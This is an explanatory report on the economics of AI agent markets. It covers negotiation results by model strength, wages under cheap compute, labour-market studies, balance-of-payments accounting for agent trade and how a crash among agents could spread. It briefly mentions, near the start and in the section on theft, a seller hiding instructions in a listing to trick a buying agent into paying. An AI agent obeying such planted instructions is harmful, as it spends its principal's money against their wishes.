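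The principal's case also depends on why the agent overspent. The agent that bought the duplicate snowboard had stayed within its budget and made a poor choice. Its principal would have a better argument if the agent had broken an explicit limit. If a seller had hidden instructions in a listing to trick the agent into buying, the seller would be the obvious party to pursue, provided it could be identified. This is one reason *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes tying every agent to its owner's legal identity.

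Technical limits are more dependable than instructions. In Prediction Arena, the software rejected any trade that an agent couldn't afford, which prevented later disputes over who owed what. But a spending limit doesn't cover every kind of commitment. An employee asked the Project Vend agents to agree in advance on a price for onions in January. They were ready to agree to 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, with one side paying the other the difference if the price changed. The shop would have paid nothing up front, but if onions had risen to 80 cents, it would have owed $60. A limit on money leaving the account would not have blocked the deal, and with a larger quantity or a more volatile good, the shop could have owed more than it had. The agents dropped the idea when another employee told them that US law bans onion futures.

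### Do better agents take money from people with worse ones?

Agents can also move wealth between the people and firms they represent without anyone breaking a rule. Tomašev and colleagues cite preliminary work by Zhu and colleagues (2025) in which more capable AI assistants negotiated better deals for their users. The office market was a newer test that used real people's belongings. In two of its four runs, each participant had an equal chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest.

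Anthropic compared prices for the same item across runs. Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. Each difference was 12% to 13% of the average price, which was about $20. A Haiku agent sold a broken folding bike for $38 in one run, and an Opus agent sold it to the same buyer for $65 in another. Participants also completed about two more deals when Opus represented them.

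Differences between the models moved no real wealth, because everyone had Opus in the run that counted. Opus may also have been better at choosing deals, in which case the price differences exaggerate its skill at haggling. Still, random assignment makes it unlikely that Opus did better only because it represented people with better things to sell.

Participants mostly didn't notice the difference, and rated deals by the two models as almost equally fair. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and the other model in another, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Asking an agent to bargain aggressively didn't clearly change prices, so people with the weaker model apparently couldn't make up for it with tougher instructions. However, Anthropic cites a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra which found that prompts do affect how well agents perform.

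A gap of $2.45 is minor for one purchase but adds up if agents trade often. An agent that made ten purchases a week at that disadvantage would cost its principal about $1,270 a year. The principal might cut spending by more than the 5 to 14 cents per dollar in the crypto data, because a loss that recurs every year is more like a pay cut than a bad investment.

Total spending in the human economy would change less than the losers' spending, since the people who got better prices could spend more. The two effects cancel only if winners and losers change their spending by the same amount for each dollar gained or lost. Suppose people who save little tend to have cheap agents and people who save a lot have expensive ones. Based on the estimates for crypto owners, for each $1,000 that moved from the first group to the second, the first would spend $140 less and the second $50 more, so total spending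 would fall by $90.

Paying for a stronger agent is worthwhile only if it gains the principal more than it costs to run, and the benefit shrinks as other people do the same. On Anthropic's estimates, if the buyer and seller both switched from Haiku to Opus, the price would change by only about 23 cents. Both would pay the AI company more, though neither would gain much from the other.

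## Do goods and services made by agents displace human sellers and workers?

When agents sell a program to an outside company, the agent economy is in effect exporting it. In the example market, agents sold a program for $1,000 and bought $600 of compute from an outside data centre to make it. If a human programmer would otherwise have got the order, she lost $1,000 of work, the data centre gained a sale, and the customer presumably got a better deal.

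The rest of the money goes to the agents' principals. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes letting agents own assets, so that they could keep their earnings and spend them on compute and energy. People who don't own data centres or power plants would then get less of the money back.

According to trade theory, human sellers can still have something to sell even if agents are better at everything, but they may not earn enough to live on.

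### Why people can still sell what agents do better

Suppose a person can write one script (a short program) or one market report in an hour, while an agent using one GPU-hour can write ten scripts or two reports of the same quality. The agent is more productive at both, but it gives up five scripts for each report it writes, while a person gives up only one. Economists therefore say that people have a comparative advantage in reports.

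Suppose people have 100 hours to work and agents have 100 GPU-hours. Without trade, people spend 50 hours on scripts and 50 on reports, while agents spend 60 GPU-hours on scripts and 40 on reports. With trade, people write only reports and sell 50 of them to agents for three scripts each, and agents move 25 GPU-hours from reports to scripts.

| | Scripts | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| People, without trade | 50 | 50 |
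| People, with trade | 150 | 50 |
| Agents' principals, without trade | 600 | 80 |
| Agents' principals, with trade | 700 | 80 |

Each side ends up with 100 more scripts, although nobody works longer or uses more chips.

Some people still lose from trade. Suppose a report and a script each take a person an hour to write, and each cost $30 before trade. Trade lowers the price of a script to $10 and leaves the price of a report unchanged. People who write reports still earn $30 an hour, which now buys three scripts instead of one. Someone who can only write scripts sees her pay fall to $10 an hour. The winners gain enough to compensate her, but they don't have to.

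Agents leave most of the reports to people because the agents' compute is scarce. At these prices, an agent earns $100 per GPU-hour from scripts but only $60 from reports. A customer who wanted reports from an agent would have to pay $50 for each one to compete with the customers who want scripts, while a person charges $30.

### When compute is cheap

A GPU-hour outside the example market costs $2, not $100. If anyone can rent as many as they like at that price, an agent can write a report for $1 of compute, and nobody will pay a person more than that. In general:

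*highest hourly wage for a task = price of a GPU-hour × (person's output per hour ÷ agent's output per GPU-hour)*

| Price of a GPU-hour | Most a person can earn per hour from reports | From scripts |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $50 | $10 |
| $20 | $10 | $2 |
| $2 | $1 | $0.20 |

People have a comparative advantage in reports in every row. But if someone needs to earn $10 an hour to pay for food and rent, she can't live on writing reports once a GPU-hour costs less than $20. If the minimum wage is higher than what she could earn writing reports, no employer would hire her to write them. Agents might make some of the things she buys cheaper, but they don't create land, and they compete with her for electricity.

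Compute could become this cheap if companies kept building data centres, or if customers had all the scripts they wanted and agents had spare GPU-hours. Economists have modelled similar possibilities. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Korinek and Suh of how wages depend on a race between automation and capital accumulation.

The limit on wages applies only to work that agents can do as well as people. If an agent needed 25 GPU-hours to write a good report, the report would cost $50 even at $2 per GPU-hour. A customer who wants a human therapist won't accept an agent at any price. Human wages could therefore stay high in some jobs and collapse in others, and the effect on workers would depend largely on how easily they could move between those jobs.

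### Lasting losses from Chinese imports

The best-known evidence on how slowly people move comes from American towns that competed with Chinese factories. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared 722 US local labour markets between 1990 and 2007. Some had many jobs in industries where Chinese imports were growing quickly, such as furniture, and others had few.

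American demand can also change imports, so Autor and his colleagues used the growth of Chinese exports to eight other rich countries to isolate the part of import growth that came from China's growing capacity. They found that an extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker lowered the share of working-age people with manufacturing jobs by about 0.6 percentage points. They estimated that Chinese competition explained about a quarter of the fall in US manufacturing employment over the period. In a 2021 follow-up, they found that few people had moved away from the worst-hit places and that employment there was still depressed in 2019, although the growth of Chinese competition had levelled off around 2010.

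This shows that a country can gain from cheap imports while some of its people lose for a decade or more. But agents' exports differ from China's in several ways:

- **Where the losers live.** Furniture factories were clustered in a few towns, whereas programmers and translators live almost everywhere. A displaced translator probably has other employers nearby, but her skill may have lost value in every city at once.
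- **How long the competition grows.** Chinese wages rose, which made Chinese goods more expensive. The cost of a given AI task has been falling, and agents may later learn to do the jobs that displaced workers moved into.
- **Where the money goes.** An agent's principal may live in the same country as the people who lost work, and spend her earnings there.
- **What governments can see.** Customs officers record a shipment of chairs. No comparable record exists for software that agents sell, which also makes it harder to limit.

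### Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

Current evidence on AI and jobs mostly comes from comparing occupations. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the payroll company ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million US employees a month. They sorted occupations into five groups, ranked by how much of the work language models could do or speed up.

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Relative to starting levels, young people's employment in the exposed groups ended 19% below that in the rest. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4%. Young people's employment fell because employers hired fewer of them, not because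 they dismissed more. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks.

The gap shrinks when the researchers allow for other differences between occupations. These estimates compare the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, using firms with records since 2018:

| What the estimate allows for | Shortfall in young workers' employment growth |
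|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 percentage points |
| Remote work | 15 points |
| Share of workers with college degrees | 9 points |
| Both of these, and interest rates | 8 points |

The last estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Controlling for education may remove an unrelated cause, but it may also remove part of AI's effect, since AI seems to be good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. They found a smaller gap in national surveys than in the ADP data, which overrepresent large firms.

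Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that remote work explains the decline better than AI does. Junior employees are harder to train and supervise when they work from home, so firms may prefer experienced people. Occupations that suit remote work also tend to be exposed to AI, and the correlation of 0.77 between the two rankings makes it easy to mistake one cause for the other.

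Lambert and Schindler studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. When they compared occupations two standard deviations apart in exposure to AI, the junior share of new hires fell by around 5 percentage points more in the more exposed occupation. They found a drop of similar size for suitability for remote work. When they considered both factors together, the effect of remote work remained and that of AI mostly disappeared. For example, they estimate that by 2025 remote work had shifted about one in 20 new hires of financial analysts from junior to senior, relative to carpenters. They found similar effects where employers had actually advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022.

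The timing also counts against AI as the original cause. Junior hiring began to decline in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT was released, as Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* emphasises. But the newsletter also argues that remote work broke junior jobs into routine tasks that machines could take over. If so, some of AI's effect on junior hiring depends on remote work, and no statistical model can cleanly separate the two.

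The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measured different outcomes over different periods. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured how many young people had jobs, up to mid-2026. When they used Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work, it removed only about 3 of the 18 points. Lambert and Schindler measured how new hires were divided between junior and senior people, and their data end in 2025.

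A third study, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026), looked directly at unemployment. Fairlie and Wu used a monthly government survey to compare graduates aged 22 to 25 in the summer of 2026 with those in previous summers. They found no spike in unemployment, even when they included graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. Unemployment also didn't rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people who hadn't been to college. They found some evidence of a link with remote work. According to TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect*, average summer unemployment among recent graduates has ranged from 6.3% to 7.8% since 2022.

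Young people could be losing access to exposed jobs without becoming unemployed. Suppose 100 of them would have worked in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs, but five in the first group take other jobs instead. Now 95 work in exposed jobs and 105 in other jobs, a gap of almost 10%, although all 200 are employed. A graduate who wanted to program but works in a shop may earn much less, and unemployment figures don't count her.

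### Freelancers

Freelance platforms are closer to the market agents would sell in, because customers there buy one job at a time. They also respond quickly to new technology because they have high turnover and little regulation, according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025).

*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarises several studies of freelance platforms. Demirci and colleagues found that job advertisements fell by 21% for writing and coding, relative to more manual work, and by 17% for image creation. Teutloff and colleagues found the sharpest declines in short jobs. Skilled freelancers in fields such as machine learning got more work, while beginners in the same fields got less. Hui and colleagues, however, found that image generators reduced the earnings of even highly rated artists.

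These studies mostly concern early chatbots and image generators. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) compared advertisements on the platform Upwork in the first halves of 2025 and 2026. Demand for content writing fell sharply, while customers increasingly wanted freelancers who could use AI as part of a larger project.

A client who stops advertising a job hasn't necessarily started buying the work from an agent. For example, a shop owner who used to pay a freelancer for product descriptions may now write them herself with ChatGPT. The freelancer loses the same income as if the shop owner had bought them from an agent, but the shop owner no longer buys descriptions from anyone.

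### Can agents do the jobs that customers pay for?

The Remote Labor Index tests whether agents could win freelance work. It consists of 240 real projects, including architecture, animation, data analysis and web applications, worth $144,000 in total. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* puts the work at more than 6,000 hours, so the average project is worth $600 and takes a professional about 25 hours. An agent attempts each project from start to finish, and three people compare the result with a professional's. The agent's automation rate is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good.

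In October 2025, the best AI agent completed 2.5% of the freelance jobs it was tested on. In July 2026, the AI model Fable 5 completed 16.1%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Two other models tested that month, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, completed 8.3% and 6.3%. Agents are improving so quickly that the July figures may already be out of date.

The share of work that agents take depends on more than their 16.1% success rate, because a customer has to find out whether the agent succeeded and hire a person if it didn't. Trying an agent first on a $600 project saves an average of 0.161 × $600, or about $97, minus the cost of the attempt and of checking it. If the agent charges $20 and a professional charges $80 to check its work, hiring a freelancer from the start would be slightly cheaper. At a success rate of 50%, trying the agent first would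 save $200 on average. Customers can also save money even while the overall success rate is low by using agents only for the kinds of work they do well.

### More code but few extra customers

Software shows what can happen when AI makes production much cheaper. Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because non-adopters from the same year might have been using AI undetected. Adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised, raised commits (saved sets of changes to code) by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and releases by only 30%.

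They explain the difference by the work that people still do, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and this human effort is 0.25, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. If both matter equally at the start, an elasticity of 0.25 gives:

*output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)*

If every quantity starts at 1, doubling the amount of code raises output by 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are invented, and a real project has several such stages, but the calculation shows how a few human reviewers can limit the output of any number of agents. Agents that could review and release software reliably would remove this limit, but they would also take over part of the reviewers' work.

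Demirer and colleagues found more new apps on three of the four marketplaces they examined and little change on the fourth, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase on any of them. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them. The data don't cover software that companies make for their own use, where AI might have had a larger effect.

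New apps that nobody uses don't take many customers from human developers, although they may make good apps harder to find. Demirer and colleagues cite evidence of harm in other markets. Goldberg and Lam found that AI-made pictures crowded out existing sellers on a stock-image site. Reimers and Waldfogel found that language models tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025, while average quality fell.

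### How much comes from trade between agents?

Almost all this evidence concerns AI that people and firms use themselves. As Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* explains, several prominent studies combine employment records with measures of how exposed each occupation is to AI or how much people in it use AI. They don't record who produced any particular piece of work. A company that needs a program could get it in several ways:

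| How the company gets the program | Who might lose work | Does one agent pay another? |
|---|---|---|
| Its own programmer writes it with AI | A junior programmer it no longer hires | No |
| It hires a freelancer who uses AI | A second freelancer who would have helped | Not usually |
| Its own agent writes it | A programmer or freelancer | Not usually |
| It buys it in the example market | A programmer or freelancer | Yes, for testing |

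The arrangement in the second row is probably common, since *From Producing to Validating* (2026) reports that freelancers readily use AI to deliver work to their customers. Payroll data could look the same for all the other rows, with one fewer programmer employed.

Even in the last row, trade between agents may not be why the programmer lost her order. Suppose one agent could have written and tested the program alone for $1,050, and buying the testing from a specialist agent lowers the price to $1,000. If the programmer charges $3,000, she would have lost the order anyway, and the trade has only saved the customer $50. The trade would matter more to her if she charged $1,020, or if no agent could finish the job alone.

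By Hodge's highest estimate, agents' x402 payments total $11,000 a month. That would buy only about 18 average projects from the Remote Labor Index, too few to affect many human sellers. Sales inside companies' own systems could be larger.

An operator could measure the effect of trade between agents by letting them subcontract on a random half of orders and making them work alone on the rest, using the same models. If agents sold more programs, or sold them for less, when they could subcontract, trade between agents would explain the difference. The operator would also need to link each sale to an outside buyer with the payments between agents that went into it. Otherwise, it would count subcontracted work such as testing twice, once when an agent bought it and again as part of the finished program.

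Finding out who lost work requires data from human sellers too. The operator could have agents start selling translations, websites and data analysis in different months, in random order. A freelance platform could then check whether human sellers' orders and earnings, including the earnings of those who left the platform, fell in each category soon after agents entered it. Customers would have to report whether they would otherwise have hired a person, used their own AI or gone without, because a human loses a sale only in the first case.

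## Which of these effects would appear in a balance of payments?

A balance of payments records a country's transactions with the rest of the world over a period, usually a quarter or a year. Nobody seems to have compiled one for an agent market, but an operator could. It would record what agents buy and sell outside the market and how much money their principals put in, but not most of the effects on other people's prices.

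### How the accounts fit together

The current account covers trade in goods and services, and income such as interest, wages and gifts. The capital account covers a few unusual items, such as sales of licences. The financial account covers changes in what residents own abroad (foreign assets) and in what foreigners own or are owed in the country (liabilities). It includes reserves, the foreign assets a central bank keeps ready to meet payments abroad or support its currency.

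Every transaction has two sides. A country that sells a $100 chair abroad has $100 more exports and $100 more foreign money. If the data were perfect, it would therefore always be true that:

*current account + capital account = increase in foreign assets − increase in liabilities*

In practice, the data come from many sources and the two sides rarely match. Statisticians enter the difference as "net errors and omissions". The International Monetary Fund (IMF) renamed this line "statistical discrepancy" in the seventh edition of its standard manual, according to its *Changes from BPM6*.

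### One quarter in the example market

Suppose the example market is a country, the operator is its central bank and the agents are its residents. Suppose also that the agents' principals and customers are residents of other countries. All figures are in millions of dollars.

| Transaction | Current account | Liabilities to principals | Reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents sell services outside | +3.0 | | +3.0 |
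| Agents buy compute | −4.2 | | −4.2 |
| Principals pay in | | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Principals withdraw | | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Total | −1.2 | +1.5 | +0.3 |

In each row, the change in reserves equals the sum of the other two columns. The totals also fit the formula, since −1.2 = 0.3 − 1.5. Reserves rise from $4.0 million to $4.3 million. The operator issues 500 million credits and cancels 470 million, which leaves 1.03 billion outstanding, officially worth $10.3 million.

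Reserves rose only because principals paid in $2.0 million of new money. Without it, reserves would have fallen to $2.3 million. At that rate, they would run out in the third quarter.

Suppose the operator measures exports by surveying customers, who report only $2.8 million of purchases. The current account deficit becomes $1.4 million, and the operator has to enter a discrepancy of $0.2 million. But a discrepancy of zero wouldn't prove the accounts were complete. If a customer pays an agent $50,000 in USDC and the agent spends it all at a data centre, the operator misses both an export and an import, and the accounts still balance.

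### Where does an agent live?

Statisticians assign residence to institutional units, which are people, firms and other bodies that can own assets and take on debts in their own right. Under IMF rules, each unit is resident in a single economy, and a company is resident in the economy under whose laws it was created. An agent owns nothing, so statisticians wouldn't treat it as a resident of any economy. They would count its trades as its principal's, wherever the chips it runs on are located.

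This turns trade between agents into trade between countries. In the $1,000 program order from the first section, suppose the customer is in Germany, the agent that takes the job has a principal in Nigeria, and the agent that does the testing has a principal in Kenya. The data centre is in Ireland and the operator is in the United States.

| Country | Exports | Imports | Change in net claims abroad |
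|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0 | $1,000 | −$1,000 |
| Nigeria | $1,000 | $900 | +$100 |
| Kenya | $300 | 0 | +$300 |
| Ireland | $600 | 0 | +$600 |
| United States | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a national balance of payments, the $300 payment for testing is a Nigerian import and a Kenyan export. It wouldn't appear there if both principals were Nigerian. It also wouldn't appear in the market's own accounts, because both agents are inside that market.

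The customer pays the operator and the operator pays the data centre, so a statistician who saw only the bank records might wrongly conclude that the United States had exported a program. The operator could correct this by reporting where its principals live. If the law let agents own assets, as Xu proposes, statisticians would also have to decide each agent's country of residence.

The choice affects the example market's own accounts too. If agents are only their principals' tools, the market consists of the operator, which holds $0.3 million more and owes $0.3 million more. Its current account is zero. The result is the same if agents count as local firms that their principals own, because statisticians attribute the profits and losses of such firms to the foreign owner as they arise. The agents' loss of $1.2 million then belongs to the principals and offsets the trade deficit. (This assumes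 that the agents used up all the compute, instead of building software they can sell later.)

### Thin prices, gifts and theft

Suppose the operator limits withdrawals, and impatient principals sell credits privately at 80 cents per dollar of official value. The 30,000 credits paid for testing are then worth $300 at the official rate or $240 at the private one. The credits outstanding are worth $10.3 million or about $8.2 million, so the price set in a private sale of $80 could change the estimate by $2 million. The IMF generally values debt securities at market prices and loans at the amount owed. Which figure to use therefore depends partly on what kind of asset a credit is.

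A gift brings nothing in return, so statisticians add a matching entry called a transfer. If the operator gave each of its 200 principals $1,000 of free credits, the current account would show $200,000 of transfers abroad, and the operator's liabilities would rise by the same amount. If the credits went to agents that counted as residents, the gift wouldn't be recorded. A payment between two agents with the same principal isn't a transaction, so many x402 payments wouldn't count.

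Theft isn't a transaction either, because the victim didn't agree to it. The IMF's *Crypto Assets Compilation Guide* (2026), a draft for consultation, treats stolen or lost tokens as "other changes in volume", a category for assets that appear or vanish without a trade. The classification is less clear when a seller hides instructions in a listing and tricks an agent into paying. The agent agreed to the purchase, but its principal might reasonably call it theft.

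### What the 2025 rules do with crypto-assets

The IMF released the seventh edition of its balance of payments manual in March 2025, according to its *Release of New Standards for Macroeconomic Statistics (BPM7)* (2025). The manual's rules on crypto-assets match those in the 2025 System of National Accounts, the international standard for measuring a country's output, income and wealth. The main test for classifying a crypto-asset is whether somebody owes its holder anything.

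| Type of token | Example | How statisticians classify it |
|---|---|---|
| General means of payment, with a claim on the issuer | USDC | Currency and deposits |
| Means of payment on one platform, with a claim on the issuer | A redeemable agent currency on a blockchain | Debt securities |
| Right to a future service | A token for cloud storage | Debt securities |
| Means of payment with no claim on anyone | Bitcoin, or a stablecoin backed only by an algorithm | Nonproduced nonfinancial asset |

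The last category also includes land and some licences, and trade in these assets goes in the capital account. Credits in the example market are entries in an ordinary database, so they aren't crypto-assets. Statisticians would probably treat them like other money that a company owes. If the operator moved them to a blockchain and still promised to redeem them, they would fit the second row.

Without that promise, the $1.5 million that principals paid in, net of withdrawals, would move to the capital account as a sale of tokens. The current and capital accounts would then add up to a surplus of $0.3 million instead of a deficit of $1.2 million. The market would appear to be lending to the rest of the world rather than borrowing from it, although the agents' trade and the operator's dollars would be the same.

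In an IMF example, a firm holds 1,000 stablecoins worth a euro each and buys 200 more while the euro rises from $1.10 to $1.20. Its country's international investment position, a statement of what residents own and owe abroad, starts with $1,100 of these coins. The purchases add $230 and the exchange rate adds $110, bringing the total to $1,440. The firm also loses $44,000 on bitcoin, which appears in its balance sheet in the national accounts but not in the international investment position, because that covers only financial assets.

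Not everyone has accepted this treatment of bitcoin. The IMF's *The Recording of Crypto Assets in Macroeconomic Statistics* reports that, when the IMF consulted on similar rules for government finance, a British respondent said the committee advising the UK's National Statistician had not yet reached a final view. The IMF may reconsider the treatment if a token without an issuer's promise becomes widely accepted as money.

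Even under settled rules, published figures might show little about agents. Tokens for use on one platform have their own line in the national accounts but not in the balance of payments, because the IMF expects cross-border trade in them to be small. Statisticians count the services of AI systems as computer services, and a chatbot's summaries and translations as information services. A program written by a person also counts as a computer service, so the total wouldn't show how much agents had sold.

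### Estimating where stablecoins go

A blockchain shows how much a wallet sent but not where its owner lives. Reuter (2025), in *Decrypting Crypto*, estimated the missing locations for stablecoin payments on six blockchains. Some people give their wallets readable names, and a language model guessed a region from those names. For example, it assigned "pijiu", Chinese for beer, to Asia and the Pacific. Reuter assigned other wallets to a region because they mostly dealt with exchanges that served it. These two methods gave about 350,000 wallets a likely region.

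Reuter then trained a statistical model to predict a wallet's region from its behaviour, such as when it was active, whether those hours shifted with daylight saving time, and which tokens and exchanges it used. The model chose the right region out of five 65% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Reuter applied it to about $2 trillion of payments in 2024 and estimated that $54 billion more left North America than arrived.

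With an accuracy of 65%, the model could produce large errors. If its mistakes are independent and spread evenly across the other four regions, it would place two wallets from the same region in different regions about 55% of the time, so many domestic payments would look international. The net figure may be more reliable because mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel. Reuter also found that net flows out of North America grew when other regions' currencies were weak, a pattern that random mistakes wouldn't produce.

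To estimate locations, Chainalysis uses the countries from which people visit crypto exchanges' websites. Its 2024 total of $1.73 trillion is close to Reuter's, but it estimates only $28 billion of flows into and out of China, compared with Reuter's $153 billion. Reuter's figure for China's net inflows is about 100 times as high as Chainalysis's. This is probably because people in China use software that hides their location to reach exchanges the country blocks, so their visits seem to come from elsewhere.

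Reuter's method might work badly for agents. An agent can trade all night, so its trading hours are weak evidence of where its principal lives. The method also assumes that unlabelled wallets behave like labelled ones. Both methods capture only one side of each transaction. If $54 billion of stablecoins left North America, something of similar value presumably came back, but neither ledgers nor website visits show whether it was goods, services or bank money.

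Payments inside a company's own system are missing altogether. *Stablecoin Integration and Stress Transmission Through Crypto-Asset Service Providers* (2026) traced $50.4 billion of crypto-assets through the wallets of Austrian service providers. It couldn't observe customers' balances, their trades on the platforms or what finally happened to money they withdrew.

Tax and bank data could fill some of these gaps. A reporting framework from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, requires crypto companies to identify their users to tax authorities. Brazil and El Salvador have added codes for crypto purchases to the systems through which banks report payments abroad. But the IMF points out that such systems miss trades between individuals and trades through accounts at foreign exchanges.

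### Labels for agent payments

Dune has gone furthest towards sorting agents' payments into economic categories. It covers x402 and the protocol from Tempo and Stripe, and counts each payment once, when the money finally moves. In its wider data on stablecoin commerce, Dune removes transfers such as companies moving their own funds, then sorts the rest by purpose and by whether each side is a business or a consumer.

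A balance of payments has to separate computer services from information services, and residents from foreigners. Dune's "commerce" label is too broad to distinguish the two types of service, and its data don't yet include buyers' and sellers' countries.

### The six channels in the accounts

The table uses the example market's own accounts, in which agents are residents and their principals are abroad. A revaluation is a change in the value of a financial asset or liability that occurs without anyone buying or selling it.

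| Channel | Flow | Revaluation | No entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion | Dollars paid in and withdrawn | Change in what credits are worth in dollars | Private sales of credits between principals |
| Arbitrage | Goods and services that traders bring in or take out | Price changes on financial assets they hold | Better or worse prices for people who don't trade with agents |
| Information in prices | None | None directly | Outsiders' new quotes and forecasts |
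| Shared inputs | Agents' own purchases of compute | None | Higher prices for other buyers |
| Principals' wealth | Gains that principals withdraw | Gains and losses on balances they keep | Changes in their spending elsewhere |
| Competing output | Agents' sales outside | None | Orders that human sellers lose |

Even where a channel produces a flow, the accounts don't record its cause. Arbitrage is recorded like any other trade. If agents' demand raised the price of a GPU-hour from $2.00 to $2.20 and agents bought as many hours as before, their compute bill would rise from $4.2 million to $4.62 million. The accounts would look the same if the price had stayed at $2.00 and agents had bought 10% more hours. If a university paid the extra 20 cents to a data centre in its own country, that payment wouldn't appear in any country's balance of payments.

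Most of the change in wealth could come from revaluations. If the operator stopped withdrawals and everyone expected to share the $4.3 million of reserves, statisticians would record a $6.0 million fall in the value of principals' claims, and a write-off if the operator went bankrupt. The principals' cancelled holidays would affect a balance of payments only if they had planned to travel abroad.

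Lost orders are the hardest effect to find, because statisticians record only sales that happen. If the German customer would otherwise have paid a programmer in India $3,000, India has lost $3,000 in exports. The accounts show the $1,000 that went to Nigeria but don't link it to India's lost sale.

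## When could a crash among agents become a crisis outside?

A crash among agents could become a crisis outside if it left people and firms unable to repay large debts and they then sold so many assets that others lost money too. A crisis here means losses big enough that banks and other lenders lend less to people who had nothing to do with the crash. Tomašev and colleagues think some risk of this always exists when an agent economy has a permeable boundary. Nobody has seen it happen, and agent markets are far too small today to cause a crisis by themselves, but events similar to most of the steps have occurred in other markets or in experiments.

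### A crash in six steps

Suppose the example market has grown 10,000 times. Principals now hold credits officially worth $100 billion, and the operator has $40 billion in reserves.

1. An AI company updates the model that most of the agents run on. The new version misreads a clause in contracts for compute and values them at almost nothing.
2. The agents all try to sell their contracts, and prices inside the market collapse.
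3. Principals begin to doubt the operator and redeem their credits. It runs out of dollars after paying $40 billion, so they are $60 billion poorer in total.
4. A quarter of the loss falls on principals who have borrowed as much as their lenders allow, with assets worth three times their equity. They have to sell twice what they lost, or $30 billion of shares.
5. Share prices fall, and other investors lose money.
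6. Agents that trade shares for other principals treat the lower prices as bad news and sell too.

| Step | Closest observed case | What remains conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Shared error | AI models from different companies made similar forecasting errors | That such an error would move a large market |
| Falling prices inside | AI agents produced bubbles and crashes in experiments | That they would do so with large sums of real money |
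| Redemptions | The run on USDC in March 2023 | A run on an agent currency |
| Forced sales | Investors cut their debts when AI shares fell in July 2026 | That losses in an agent market would cause such sales |
| Lower prices outside | Arbitrage spread the 2010 flash crash from futures to shares | That a fall would spread from an agent market |
| More selling by agents | Some AI models followed price trends in an experiment when others did | That they would do so with real shares |

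Forced sales often stop well short of a crisis. According to The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see 'sharper correction', Bank of England warns*, the Bank of England found that investors who had taken on too much risk worsened July's fall in AI shares by selling to reduce their debts, but the trouble didn't spread to core markets. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) describes a similar case, in which hedge funds cutting their debts seem to have contributed to a rise in French government bond yields, with limited effects on other markets. The Bank still warns that such selling could harm the banks that lend to these funds if markets were under severe stress.

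### What makes the losses grow

Suppose each $1 billion of sales lowers share prices by 0.01%, and investors who borrow own $2 trillion of shares. They lose $0.2 billion for each $1 billion that someone else sells. If they are already at a limit of three times their equity, they have to sell another $0.4 billion. Suppose agents that react to the lower prices sell $0.3 billion more. If each round of selling has the same effect:

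*total sales = first sales ÷ (1 − further sales caused by each dollar sold)*

The table starts from the $30 billion of forced sales above. All these figures are invented.

| Limit on investors' assets | Do agents react? | Further sales per dollar | Total sales | Fall in share prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times equity | No | $0.40 | $50 billion | 0.5% |
| 3 times equity | Yes | $0.70 | $100 billion | 1% |
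| 4 times equity | Yes | $0.90 | $300 billion | 3% |
| 5 times equity | Yes | $1.10 | Keep growing | Keeps growing |

In the last row, each round of selling is larger than the one before. The selling would end only when enough buyers appeared, the exchange halted trading, or the sellers ran out of shares.

The channels do more damage together than separately. At a limit of three times equity, investors' forced sales alone would add $20 billion to the first $30 billion, and agents' reactions alone would add about $13 billion. Together they would add $70 billion, because each causes more of the other, so a regulator who studied one channel at a time would underestimate the damage.

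Even so, a 1% fall in share prices isn't a crisis. At the example market's original size, the first sales would be only $3 million. If principals had no debts, they wouldn't have to sell anything, but they would still be $60 billion poorer. If their spending changed by 9 cents per dollar of wealth, the estimate for crypto owners, it would fall by about $5.4 billion a year.

The same $60 billion loss could be more dangerous if it happened quickly. Suppose an operator keeps enough cash to redeem 5% of its credits. If principals redeem 1% an hour, the operator has five hours to sell other assets, but if agents redeem 1% a minute, it has five minutes. Fast agents could also end a crash sooner by buying when prices were low, if they had the money and their instructions allowed it.

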